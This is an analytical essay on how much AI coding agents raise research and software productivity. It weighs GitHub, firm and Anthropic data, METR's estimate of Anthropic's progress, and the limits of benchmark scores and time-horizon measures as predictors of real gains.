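Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which software passes through a chain of stages, from lines of code to releases. At each stage, developers combine the previous stage's output with their own effort, for example by reviewing pull requests before merging them. The best-fitting elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, so extra code is of little use without extra review.

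In the model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input rises by 1%, and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ, which is −3 when σ is 0.25. If θ were one half, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold, or even without limit, would raise output by 26%. With a σ of 1, a tenfold increase would more than triple output.

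The model also implies that a modest tool near the end of the chain can raise releases more than an excellent one near the start. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so its gain has to pass through five more stages, while the gain from an agent that produces whole pull requests has to pass through only two. The model's main simplification is that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. If developers spent some of the time they saved on coding on review, more of the gain would reach releases.

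Some features of the data make the drop from commits to releases look steeper than it is for a typical developer. The releases figure covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool. Among Claude Code users, the analysis of commits covers 17,346 people and the analysis of releases covers 2,800. The percentages are also averages of individual developers' gains, not gains in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Gains were larger among less active developers, so total coding activity probably rose by less than 180%.

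People often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy stretch, which could make any tool seem more useful than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis on products without AI, such as a paid GitHub subscription, and found very small effects. This suggests that timing explains little of the effect measured for AI tools, but the results come from people who chose to adopt those tools and may not apply to people who did not.

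A bottleneck is one explanation for the shrinking gain, and Cadillac tasks are another. If a developer uses an agent to make 20 trivial improvements that she would never have made by hand, her commits rise but her releases don't, even if nobody is waiting for a review. Faster review would lead to more useful software if review is the bottleneck, but not if the extra commits are Cadillac tasks.

Evidence from app marketplaces slightly favors the second explanation. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience also rose. Demirer and colleagues say that the extra apps may be of low quality or that users may need more time to discover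 them, and that they cannot tell which from their data.

### Review as a bottleneck inside companies

The GitHub data cover only public projects, while most professional developers work on private code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar meetings and entries in Jira, a program that teams use to list and assign work.

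Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not yet done so or never did. The design works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot schemes delay some firms more than others, for reasons unrelated to how fast the firms are growing.

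| Change after the firm adopted the tool | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Jira issues and projects completed | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

Assistants had a statistically significant effect only on commits. All three effects of agents on coding were significant, but the firms did not clearly finish more work. The estimates for agents rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, but a smaller rise, such as 5%, would fit the data.

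After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Suppose a team of five works 200 hours a week, and each feature takes eight hours to write and two to review, so the team finishes 20 features. Agents halve the writing time, but reviewers now need three hours per feature. If the engineers share the work freely, each feature takes seven hours and the team finishes about 29, a gain of 43%, although a log of the agent sessions would show a 2x speedup. If only one of the five knows the code well enough to review it, she can review only 13 features in her 40 hours, and the team's output falls by a third from the original 20.

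The firms might have been finishing the same number of issues while the issues became larger or harder, which would hide a real gain. To check this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change. Firms also did not seem to be producing the same amount with fewer people. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

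The coding gains here are much smaller than on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that has adopted a tool, including engineers who rarely open it, while Demirer and colleagues count people who started using one. The firm-wide figure is closer to the effect of making AI available to a whole workforce. Both datasets end in March 2026, so neither covers the stronger agents released since then.

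### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports a far larger rise in code than the firms in the Jellyfish data. *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company's eightfold figure for merged code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In a July 2026 note, Kwa estimated how much more valuable the researchers' work must have become for them to produce that much code. He assumed that they spent half their time on coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that people divide their time sensibly. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives a value uplift of the square root of 8, or 2.83x. The note presents his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

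The estimate depends surprisingly little on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. In the engineer example, an eightfold speed-up on coding gave value uplifts from 1.78x to 8x, depending on σ. Kwa instead holds the amount of code at eightfold and works out the speed-up that would have produced it.

| σ | Speed-up on coding needed | Share of time now spent on coding | Value uplift |
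|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If σ is low, people have little use for more code, so they would produce eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, and they spend the hours they save on other work. If σ is high, extra code is valuable, so people spend most of the day on it and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase. The value uplift is close to 2.8x in both cases.

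This stability is partly luck. Near σ = 1, a change in σ affects the result in proportion to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the factor by which code output has grown. That expression is zero when M is e², about 7.4, which is close to the 8-fold growth used here. If Anthropic's code output grew 30-fold, the same formulas would give a value uplift of 3.5x at σ = 0.5 and 8.5x at σ = 2. The estimate will become less certain if output keeps rising, and Kwa thinks growth may already have passed tenfold by the end of June.

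The 2.83x figure is also based on the assumption that AI speeds up every kind of code equally. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, than with code that an expensive training run depends on. Kwa modelled this by setting the speed-up on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code and treating the two kinds as complements.

| Share of pre-AI coding time spent on low-stakes code | Speed-up, low-stakes | Speed-up, high-stakes | Value uplift |
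|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

Every row has the same eightfold increase in lines, but most of the extra lines are low-stakes, so the total is worth less. The selection effect arises because people produce far more of the code that suits AI, and a line count weights all code equally. Kwa dismisses shares outside this range because a lower share would require a speed-up of more than 45x, and a higher one would mean that researchers wrote hardly any important code before AI.

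### Kwa's objections to his own estimate

One of Kwa's three plausible reasons why the true uplift might be below 2x is that AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed issues both with and without AI allowed, and their finished pull requests were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing by the middle of that range, 1.83, reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of between 1.84x and 2.08x.

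He doubts that the length of AI-written code explains more than a factor of about two. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, so the switch from human to AI code could not have caused most of the later growth. Code per person was then 2.5 times its old level, and it rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times a quarter later. But he concedes that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could let it grow longer still.

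Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa puts its minimum value at one twenty-fifth that of the code people would otherwise write by hand, so it could be worth very little. His formulas already allow for each extra line being worth less than the one before, but they would still overstate the uplift if people produced more low-value code than a sensible person would.

The last of the three errors arises when people write code because it is fun or convenient, or because their organisation encourages it. The time they spend on it then no longer indicates its value. Kwa expects this error to grow with uplift, whereas the error from the extra length of AI's code is probably closer to a constant factor.

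The objections are more serious together. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, commented that if AI's code were 1.5 times as long and about half of it had very little value, Anthropic would be producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. By the Cobb-Douglas formula, that gives an uplift of about 1.6x, close to the 1.55x that Redwood Research guessed for Mythos Preview. Rush agreed that a single researcher could plausibly have an uplift of 2x, but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one number.

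Kwa notes that the eightfold figure is a mean over contributors and does not measure the median contributor's increase. Suppose ten people used to write the same amount of code, and now nine of them write twice as much and the tenth writes 62 times as much. Their mean output is eight times what it was. Applying the formula to each person separately gives an average uplift of 2.06x, compared with 2.83x when it is applied to the mean, because each extra line adds less value the more code a person writes.

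Kwa's first estimate could also be too low, because he assumed that AI helps only with coding. If it made the other work 1.3 times as fast, that estimate would rise to 3.22x. He thinks the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2x and puts it at about 2.5x. Because many of the possible corrections lower the figure, and he had little data on any of them, 2.5x is better read as a plausible upper estimate than as a central one.

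### Two estimates of how well code replaces other work

Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to set a minimum for σ. If σ were zero, code output could at most have doubled, because even if coding took no time, researchers could only double the other half of their work and would have no use for more code than that. At σ = 0.3, they would be coding 114 times as fast and spending 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. He thinks it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times as fast and takes more than 17% of their time, which implies that σ is at least 0.5.

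Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, half that. Kwa's formulas would then still give a value uplift of about 2.5x, but only if Anthropic's researchers were coding about 270 times as fast and spending 1.5% of their time on it, and nobody has suggested figures like these.

The two numbers describe different choices, so both could be right. Kwa's σ relates coding to all other research work, for a person who can move hours between them. Demirer and colleagues' σ relates the output of one stage of software production to the human effort at the next, with that effort held fixed. Extra code may be nearly useless to a fixed number of reviewers but quite useful to a researcher who can run more experiments with it. Experimental code may also need less review than software that other people will rely on.

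Kwa's minimum also depends on useful code really having grown eightfold. If it had grown only fourfold, a σ of 0.25 would require coding to be about 23 times as fast, which is at the limit of what he considers reasonable. Researchers would then spend about 9% of their time on coding, still below his other limit. Anthropic could largely resolve this, as Kwa suggests, by measuring how much of their time its staff now spend on coding and comparing that with the share before AI. But if people code partly for fun, the comparison still would not show what the code is worth.

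Applying his formula to the GitHub developers gives another reason to distrust counts of lines. After adopting all three kinds of tool, they wrote 17.3 times as many lines, which would imply a value uplift of 4.2x if they too spent half their time coding. They made 1.3 times as many releases. Releases may have become larger or better, but each would have to be worth more than three times as much as before to produce a 4.2x uplift.

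### METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress

An AI company's finished work is its models. Their quality depends on everything the staff do, including the planning they do themselves and the days they spend waiting for experiments to run. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from METR examined Anthropic's internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

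METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's progress on the index has been about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR judged that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. From this and the confidential evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and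 October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x.

The estimated speedup has risen as estimates have included newer models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.7x, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes later, unreleased models. According to thezvi, a document on Opus 5.5 from six weeks before METR's report put the speedup at 1.5x or more.

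Hiring, more computing power and better ideas can also speed up a company's work, so a faster index does not isolate the uplift from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but this is a subjective estimate, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

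### Why staff report 12x

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, and four times the median speed uplift of 3x among the technical workers METR (2026) surveyed in early 2026.

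METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort, by adding emoji reactions to a message, and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. It is also unclear who voted, and a few very high answers may have raised the average.

The 12x and 1.9x figures differ partly because the poll asked staff to compare their pace with AI to their pace without it, while the index compares Anthropic with its own recent past, when staff already used AI. In August 2025, staff said Claude let them get 50% more done. If that was right, 12 times their pace without AI is eight times their August pace. The poll was also about the best model in October, while the index covers a year in which staff mostly had weaker models.

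Task choice probably explains part of the rest. According to Brinsa, a researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so staff left some experiments undone, and that they try far more ideas with AI. Poll respondents who imagine doing all of today's experiments by hand are estimating speed uplift on the with-AI task list. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's original work 23 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. She could truthfully answer 12x, which is her speed uplift on the with-AI list in the engineer's model, although the same model gives her a speed uplift of 1.9x on the pre-AI list and a value uplift of 4.8x.

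Computing power limits how much an individual's gain speeds up the company, because quickly written experiments still have to wait for machines to run them. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which, if computing power stays the same, a company's pace of progress is proportional to its researchers' uplift raised to the power 0.55. Doubling the pace would then take an uplift of about 3.5x. Other estimates of the uplift needed are higher, and applying the same kind of formula to each gives very different results.

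| Uplift needed to double the company's pace | Pace implied by an uplift of 12x | Uplift that would explain a pace of 1.9x |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x (Greenblatt) | 3.9x | 3.2x |
| 5x (Redwood Research's post on Mythos Preview) | 2.9x | 4.4x |
| 40x (Anthropic) | 1.6x | 30x |

Limited computing power could explain the whole gap under Anthropic's figure, even if every vote in the poll were accurate, and it explains much but not all of the gap under Greenblatt's. If the researcher's value uplift of 4.8x were typical of the whole staff, Greenblatt's formula would give a pace of 2.4x, so task choice and computing power together could explain most of the difference between 12x and METR's estimate. This calculation shows only that the two figures can be reconciled, since other combinations of causes would fit just as well.

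Staff may also misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI. The two ways of correcting for the developers' error in METR's early-2025 trial give results even further apart here than they did for METR's survey. Taking two thirds of the estimated speedup lowers it from 12x to 8x, which would leave most of the gap. Subtracting 39 percentage points from the time saved lowers the speedup to 2.1x, which would remove nearly all of the gap.

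Nobody has worked out how much of the gap each of these causes explains. METR's judgement about company-wide progress is based on much more than the polls, so the gap is a good reason to distrust 12x as a measure of how fast Anthropic is progressing. It is much weaker evidence of how much any one researcher misjudges her own work.

### What the index counts

Anthropic's researchers don't choose which of their own tasks go into the index, so it avoids the bias that comes from researchers choosing what to hand over to AI. But it is biased towards tasks with answers that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define. If AI has made researchers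 especially good at improving models on checkable tasks, the index would rise faster than the models' usefulness.

METR lists other reasons why its figure might be too high. One is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. The figure may also be too low, because the index has sometimes understated how much new models change in practice and some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

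Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

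The difference between the public and private versions can matter. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

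## Agent scores on tasks fixed in advance

The index that METR used to judge Anthropic's progress combines scores on many benchmarks, so it depends on which tasks the benchmark authors chose. They choose tasks that they can obtain, that an AI system can attempt from written instructions, and that somebody can mark at a reasonable cost, rather than drawing tasks at random from researchers' weekly work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that most existing data on the automation of AI research comes from benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens in practice.

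### From paid work to a benchmark

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried to build a benchmark from work people had done for money. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and bought 550 finished projects from freelancers in those fields.

They then removed work they could not test. At the start they dropped 21 categories, including physical labour (such as local photography), work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking) and work that is hard to inspect in a web browser (such as back-end development). Reviewers later removed individual projects that needed contact with a client or came in file formats the testing platform could not display. The finished benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories. Of these, 33 came from people whose work the researchers found online.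 The other 207 are all that remained of the original 550, fewer than four in ten.

Each exclusion makes sense for a benchmark, but together they remove projects that require asking a client what they meant, working in a team or waiting a month to find out whether an idea was any good. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI system could score 100% and still do worse than people on the work they left out. They also say that the filtering changed the mix only slightly, and that the projects take people about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. That comparison covers only length, and a project that needs ten calls with a client and one that needs none can both take 11.5 hours, the median in the benchmark.

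Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Newer agents have since replaced all those tested, so the figure is out of date, but the results also show how much the weighting of tasks matters. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both succeeded on 2.1% of projects, but the projects Sonnet completed were worth about 50% more.

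### METR's time-horizon tasks

METR's time-horizon tasks are closer to AI research, but few involve doing research. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes the original suite of 170 tasks.

| Set | Tasks | Time they take people | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps |
| HCAST | 97 | About a minute to 30 hours | Mostly software, with some simple look-ups |
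| RE-Bench | 7 | At least 8 hours | AI research and development |

About 39% of the tasks take a person half a minute or less, and 4% are complex research tasks. This would badly distort an ordinary average score, but METR does not report one. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve, to each agent's results. If an agent's time horizon is h, the curve gives its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

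1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals the horizon h, the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, the agent would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve adjusts for the length of the tasks in the suite, but not for their kind. If the suite has no task that involves persuading a colleague, the curve still gives an hour-long persuasion task the same chance of success as an hour-long coding task.

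The curve has only two adjustable numbers per agent, which can produce odd results. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at long tasks. Its success rate then declines more slowly with task length, so the fitted curve flattens and drops at the short end. If β fell from 1 to 0.6 in the example, the 50% horizon would stay at four hours, but the 80% horizon would fall from one hour to about 24 minutes. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company logs uses 80% horizons, so it has the same weakness.

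METR lists five ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes them. A program scores every task, so the tasks can't be very open-ended. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. The environment usually changes only when the agent changes it.

METR scored its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that capture such differences. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, because the messier tasks are more like real engineering. He is right that they are a better guide to ordinary work, but the study dates from March 2025 and its models are long out of date. A success rate also depends on task length, so 30% on the messier half does not directly imply a shorter time horizon.

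METR changed the suite in January 2026. METR (2026) wrote that it had updated the pool without rigid selection criteria and that the new suite therefore measures something slightly different. It also wrote that it needs to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. Until it does, nobody can say how representative the suite is, because there is no stated population of tasks to compare it with.

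### Disputes over the chart

Witkin most harshly criticizes the human completion times. METR's original chart used 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, mostly by people METR found through its staff's professional contacts. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards people for being slow, which would make tasks look longer and AI look better.

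Two bonuses complicate this. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took on the task, and the fastest person also received their full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that takes people two hours on average, someone paid $75 an hour would earn $300 by finishing in three hours, but about $338 by finishing first in an hour and a half. The scheme therefore encourages people to work quickly if they think they can finish first, and slowly otherwise.

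*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, tests how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could really be 4.3 hours or 23 hours.

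Some of the error is in the opposite direction from the one Witkin suspected. METR averages only the successful human attempts. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after eight, METR records two hours, although many people would need longer. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The post does not test for one possible bias, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, because METR has not released the data. Suppose the best model's horizon really rose from one hour to 16 hours in a year, which is four doublings, or one every three months. If unusually fast engineers did the hardest tasks in half the normal time, the chart would show a rise from one hour to eight, or one doubling every four months, and METR would underestimate how fast the horizon is growing.

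Human time can also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an agent is about as likely to succeed at a 30-minute task as at a two-minute one, a user who hands over the longer task saves far more time with about the same risk of failure.

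The horizons of the strongest models are especially uncertain because METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if the model fails enough tasks in the suite. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) said in March 2026 that its results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as models failed fewer tasks. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

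None of these checks tests the choice of tasks. Even if a doubling time holds up under every assumption about human speed, it can still describe only tasks that a program can mark. METR's supporters reply that other benchmarks show similar trends. In a comment on Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin answers that those benchmarks share the same faults, since many rely on guesses about human times, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on them. Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence if they all needed tasks that were easy to mark.

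Some models may also have seen the answers. About a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the task families in METR's suite and found that 11 have public solutions and another ten have public tasks. A model that has memorised solutions will do better on the benchmark than on a researcher's new problem.

### Longer tasks, judgement and a training race

Kinniment and colleagues tried to fix some of these problems in METR's update of 20 November 2026. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

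The models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Tests like these are closer to research than automatically marked coding exercises are, but they are still a handful of tasks that METR chose because they matter to it. "Useful to a METR researcher" is also a strict standard. A design that scores zero might still contain an idea that a researcher could use in her own.

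The two kinds of result can't be meaningfully averaged into one score without knowing how researchers spend their time. If 30% of the time a researcher spent on her pre-AI task list went to work that needs judgement AI cannot supply, AI can speed up that list by at most about 3.3x, however long the checkable tasks it can complete.

METR has also tried measuring AI research with a single task that has no upper limit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR used interviews and a model's estimates to calculate that each 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500.

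METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a record that was already highly optimised. At the rate METR uses, people would improve it by about 4% for that money. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR calls the budget at which AI and people achieve equal improvement the "expenditure horizon". It ranged from zero to $3,300 for the six models.

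The speedrun gives a finer measure than pass or fail, and it includes the cost of computing. But METR could use it only because the goal never changes and runs are scored by time. Contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work, and an agent that helped them discard bad ideas sooner could speed them up a lot without setting a record. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many were not very original.

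### Why a score and a gain differ

Suppose a researcher has many tasks that each take her four hours by hand. She spends half an hour per task explaining it to an agent and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent's work is useless. Comparing five imaginary agents shows that the agent score is a poor guide to her speed uplift.

| What the agent does | Agent score | Average time per task | Speed uplift |
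|---|---|---|---|
| Completes 60% of tasks; the rest are useless | 60% | 2.1 hours | 1.90x |
| Passes automatic tests on 60%, but each pass needs two more hours of her work; the rest are useless | 60% | 3.3 hours | 1.21x |
| Completes 20%; she can repair the rest in half an hour each | 20% | 0.9 hours | 4.44x |
| Completes 30%, and she cannot tell which in advance | 30% | 3.3 hours | 1.21x |
| Completes 30%, and she knows which and does the rest by hand | 30% | 2.95 hours | 1.36x |

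The agent with the lowest benchmark score may help a freelancer most if its work is usually close enough for her to finish. Benchmarks give no credit for work that is nearly right. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, evaluators marked 36% of the agents' deliverables as incomplete and 46% as poor in quality, and some of those might have saved a freelancer time as first drafts.

OpenAI's staff seem to value agents that often fail when working alone. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In October the company's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. The poll was small and didn't measure time saved, but the answers make sense if people can fix many of the agents' failures.

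Human help can also take more time than an agent's score suggests. An agent that needs half as many corrections may fail in more complicated ways, so each correction may take longer. METR wrote in its January note that estimating uplift from a time horizon requires much richer data, such as screen recordings or code editor logs, on how people spend their time when working with an agent.

The gap between the two agents that score 60% comes from how success is tested, since automatic tests miss faults that a colleague would want fixed. The Remote Labor Index is stricter and requires the agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's finished project. A researcher who only wants a rough chart would accept much lower quality.

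Benchmarks usually make an agent attempt every task, but a person can choose which tasks to give it. Mazeika and colleagues account for this with "autoflation", which measures how much the cost of a fixed bundle of projects falls when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each. Suppose four projects cost $100, $200, $300 and $1,400 from freelancers, and an agent can do only the first, for $10, and the third, for $30. The agent's score is 50%, but the cost of the bundle falls by 18%, from $2,000 to $1,640.

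Autoflation assumes that the buyer finds out for free which attempts succeeded. If an expert charged $25 to check each of the four attempts, the saving would fall to 13%. Autoflation also leaves out any new projects that a buyer would order at the lower prices, as does speed uplift on the pre-AI task list.

The remaining cause is that the tasks differ, and this error can also go either way. Naam says that benchmarks have a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks, which makes AI look better than it is at messy research. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR employee, gives examples of the opposite error. By February 2026, agents had written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. This was better than a simple reading of the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. Both accounts can be true if agents do best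 on exactly specified work, because METR's tasks are more clear-cut than most office work but less precisely specified than a compiler.

### Reweighting a score to a person's work

If the mix of tasks were the only difference, arithmetic could correct for it. In OpenAI's logs, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them and 25% of tasks writing code for inference. Suppose a benchmark contained equal numbers of each kind and agents did equally well on it. The agent score would be 46%. (OpenAI's 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks is a separate figure that happens to match.)

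If a researcher gave her agents tasks that were 70% monitoring, 20% launching and 10% inference code, they would succeed on about 65% of them (0.7 × 79% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.1 × 25%).

| Weights for monitoring, launching and inference code | Average success |
|---|---|
| Equal | 46% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 65% |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 32% |
| The 70/20/10 mix, weighted by hours | 35% |

The last row assumes that a monitoring job takes a person 15 minutes, a launch an hour and a piece of inference code eight hours. Inference code then makes up 68% of the hours, though it is a tenth of the tasks the researcher hands over. Her agents would succeed at 65% of the tasks she gives them but 35% of the work measured in hours. Estimating how much time she could save requires weighting the tasks by hours, preferably the hours they would take by hand.

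To reweight a score to represent a whole job, a researcher needs a list of all the job's tasks, including those people never give to AI, and a success rate for each kind. Suppose monitoring and launching each take 10% of someone's working hours, inference code takes 20%, and the other 60% goes on meetings, planning and reading, for which no success rate exists. The known rates average 41% when weighted by hours. The rate for the whole job could be anywhere from 16%, if agents fail at everything else, to 76%, if they succeed at all of it. Measuring the success rate on inference code more precisely would barely narrow that range.

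Measuring the success rate for each kind of work also takes many tasks. The Remote Labor Index has about ten projects per category. An agent that completed five out of ten could have a true success rate between about 19% and 81%. If a company sorted its work into ten kinds and five lengths and wanted to measure the success rate for each combination to within ten percentage points, it would need about 5,000 tasks.

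Even a complete table of success rates by kind of task would miss differences within each kind. OpenAI's 25% for inference code covers only the inference code that researchers chose to hand over. If they hand over only the easier half of that work, and agents would succeed at 5% of the harder half, the rate across all of it is 15%. A benchmark could also be unrepresentative if it included only inference code with a clear specification. Finer categories help, but each extra category needs more tasks. The weights also need regular updating, because people change what they hand over as agents improve.

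### When a score would predict a gain

Reweighting corrects the mix of tasks, but the result is still a success rate. To estimate speed uplift, a researcher also needs to know how long people spend explaining tasks, checking work and repairing failures. In the simplest case, failures are useless and the person hands over everything. If the agent succeeds at a share p of her tasks, measured in hours, and explaining and checking take a share c of the time the tasks would take by hand, her speed uplift is

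1 / (c + 1 − p)

| Agent score | Explaining and checking take 5% of the time by hand | Explaining and checking take 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82x | 1.43x |
| 80% | 4.00x | 2.50x |
| 95% | 10.00x | 4.00x |

At a score of 50%, cutting the time for explaining and checking from 20% to 5% raises her uplift by about a quarter. At 95%, the same cut raises it by a factor of 2.5. As agents approach perfect scores, the score therefore becomes a worse guide to uplift, and the time a person still spends on each task becomes a better one. This may partly explain how high benchmark scores can occur alongside modest gains, although unsuitable benchmark tasks could have the same effect.

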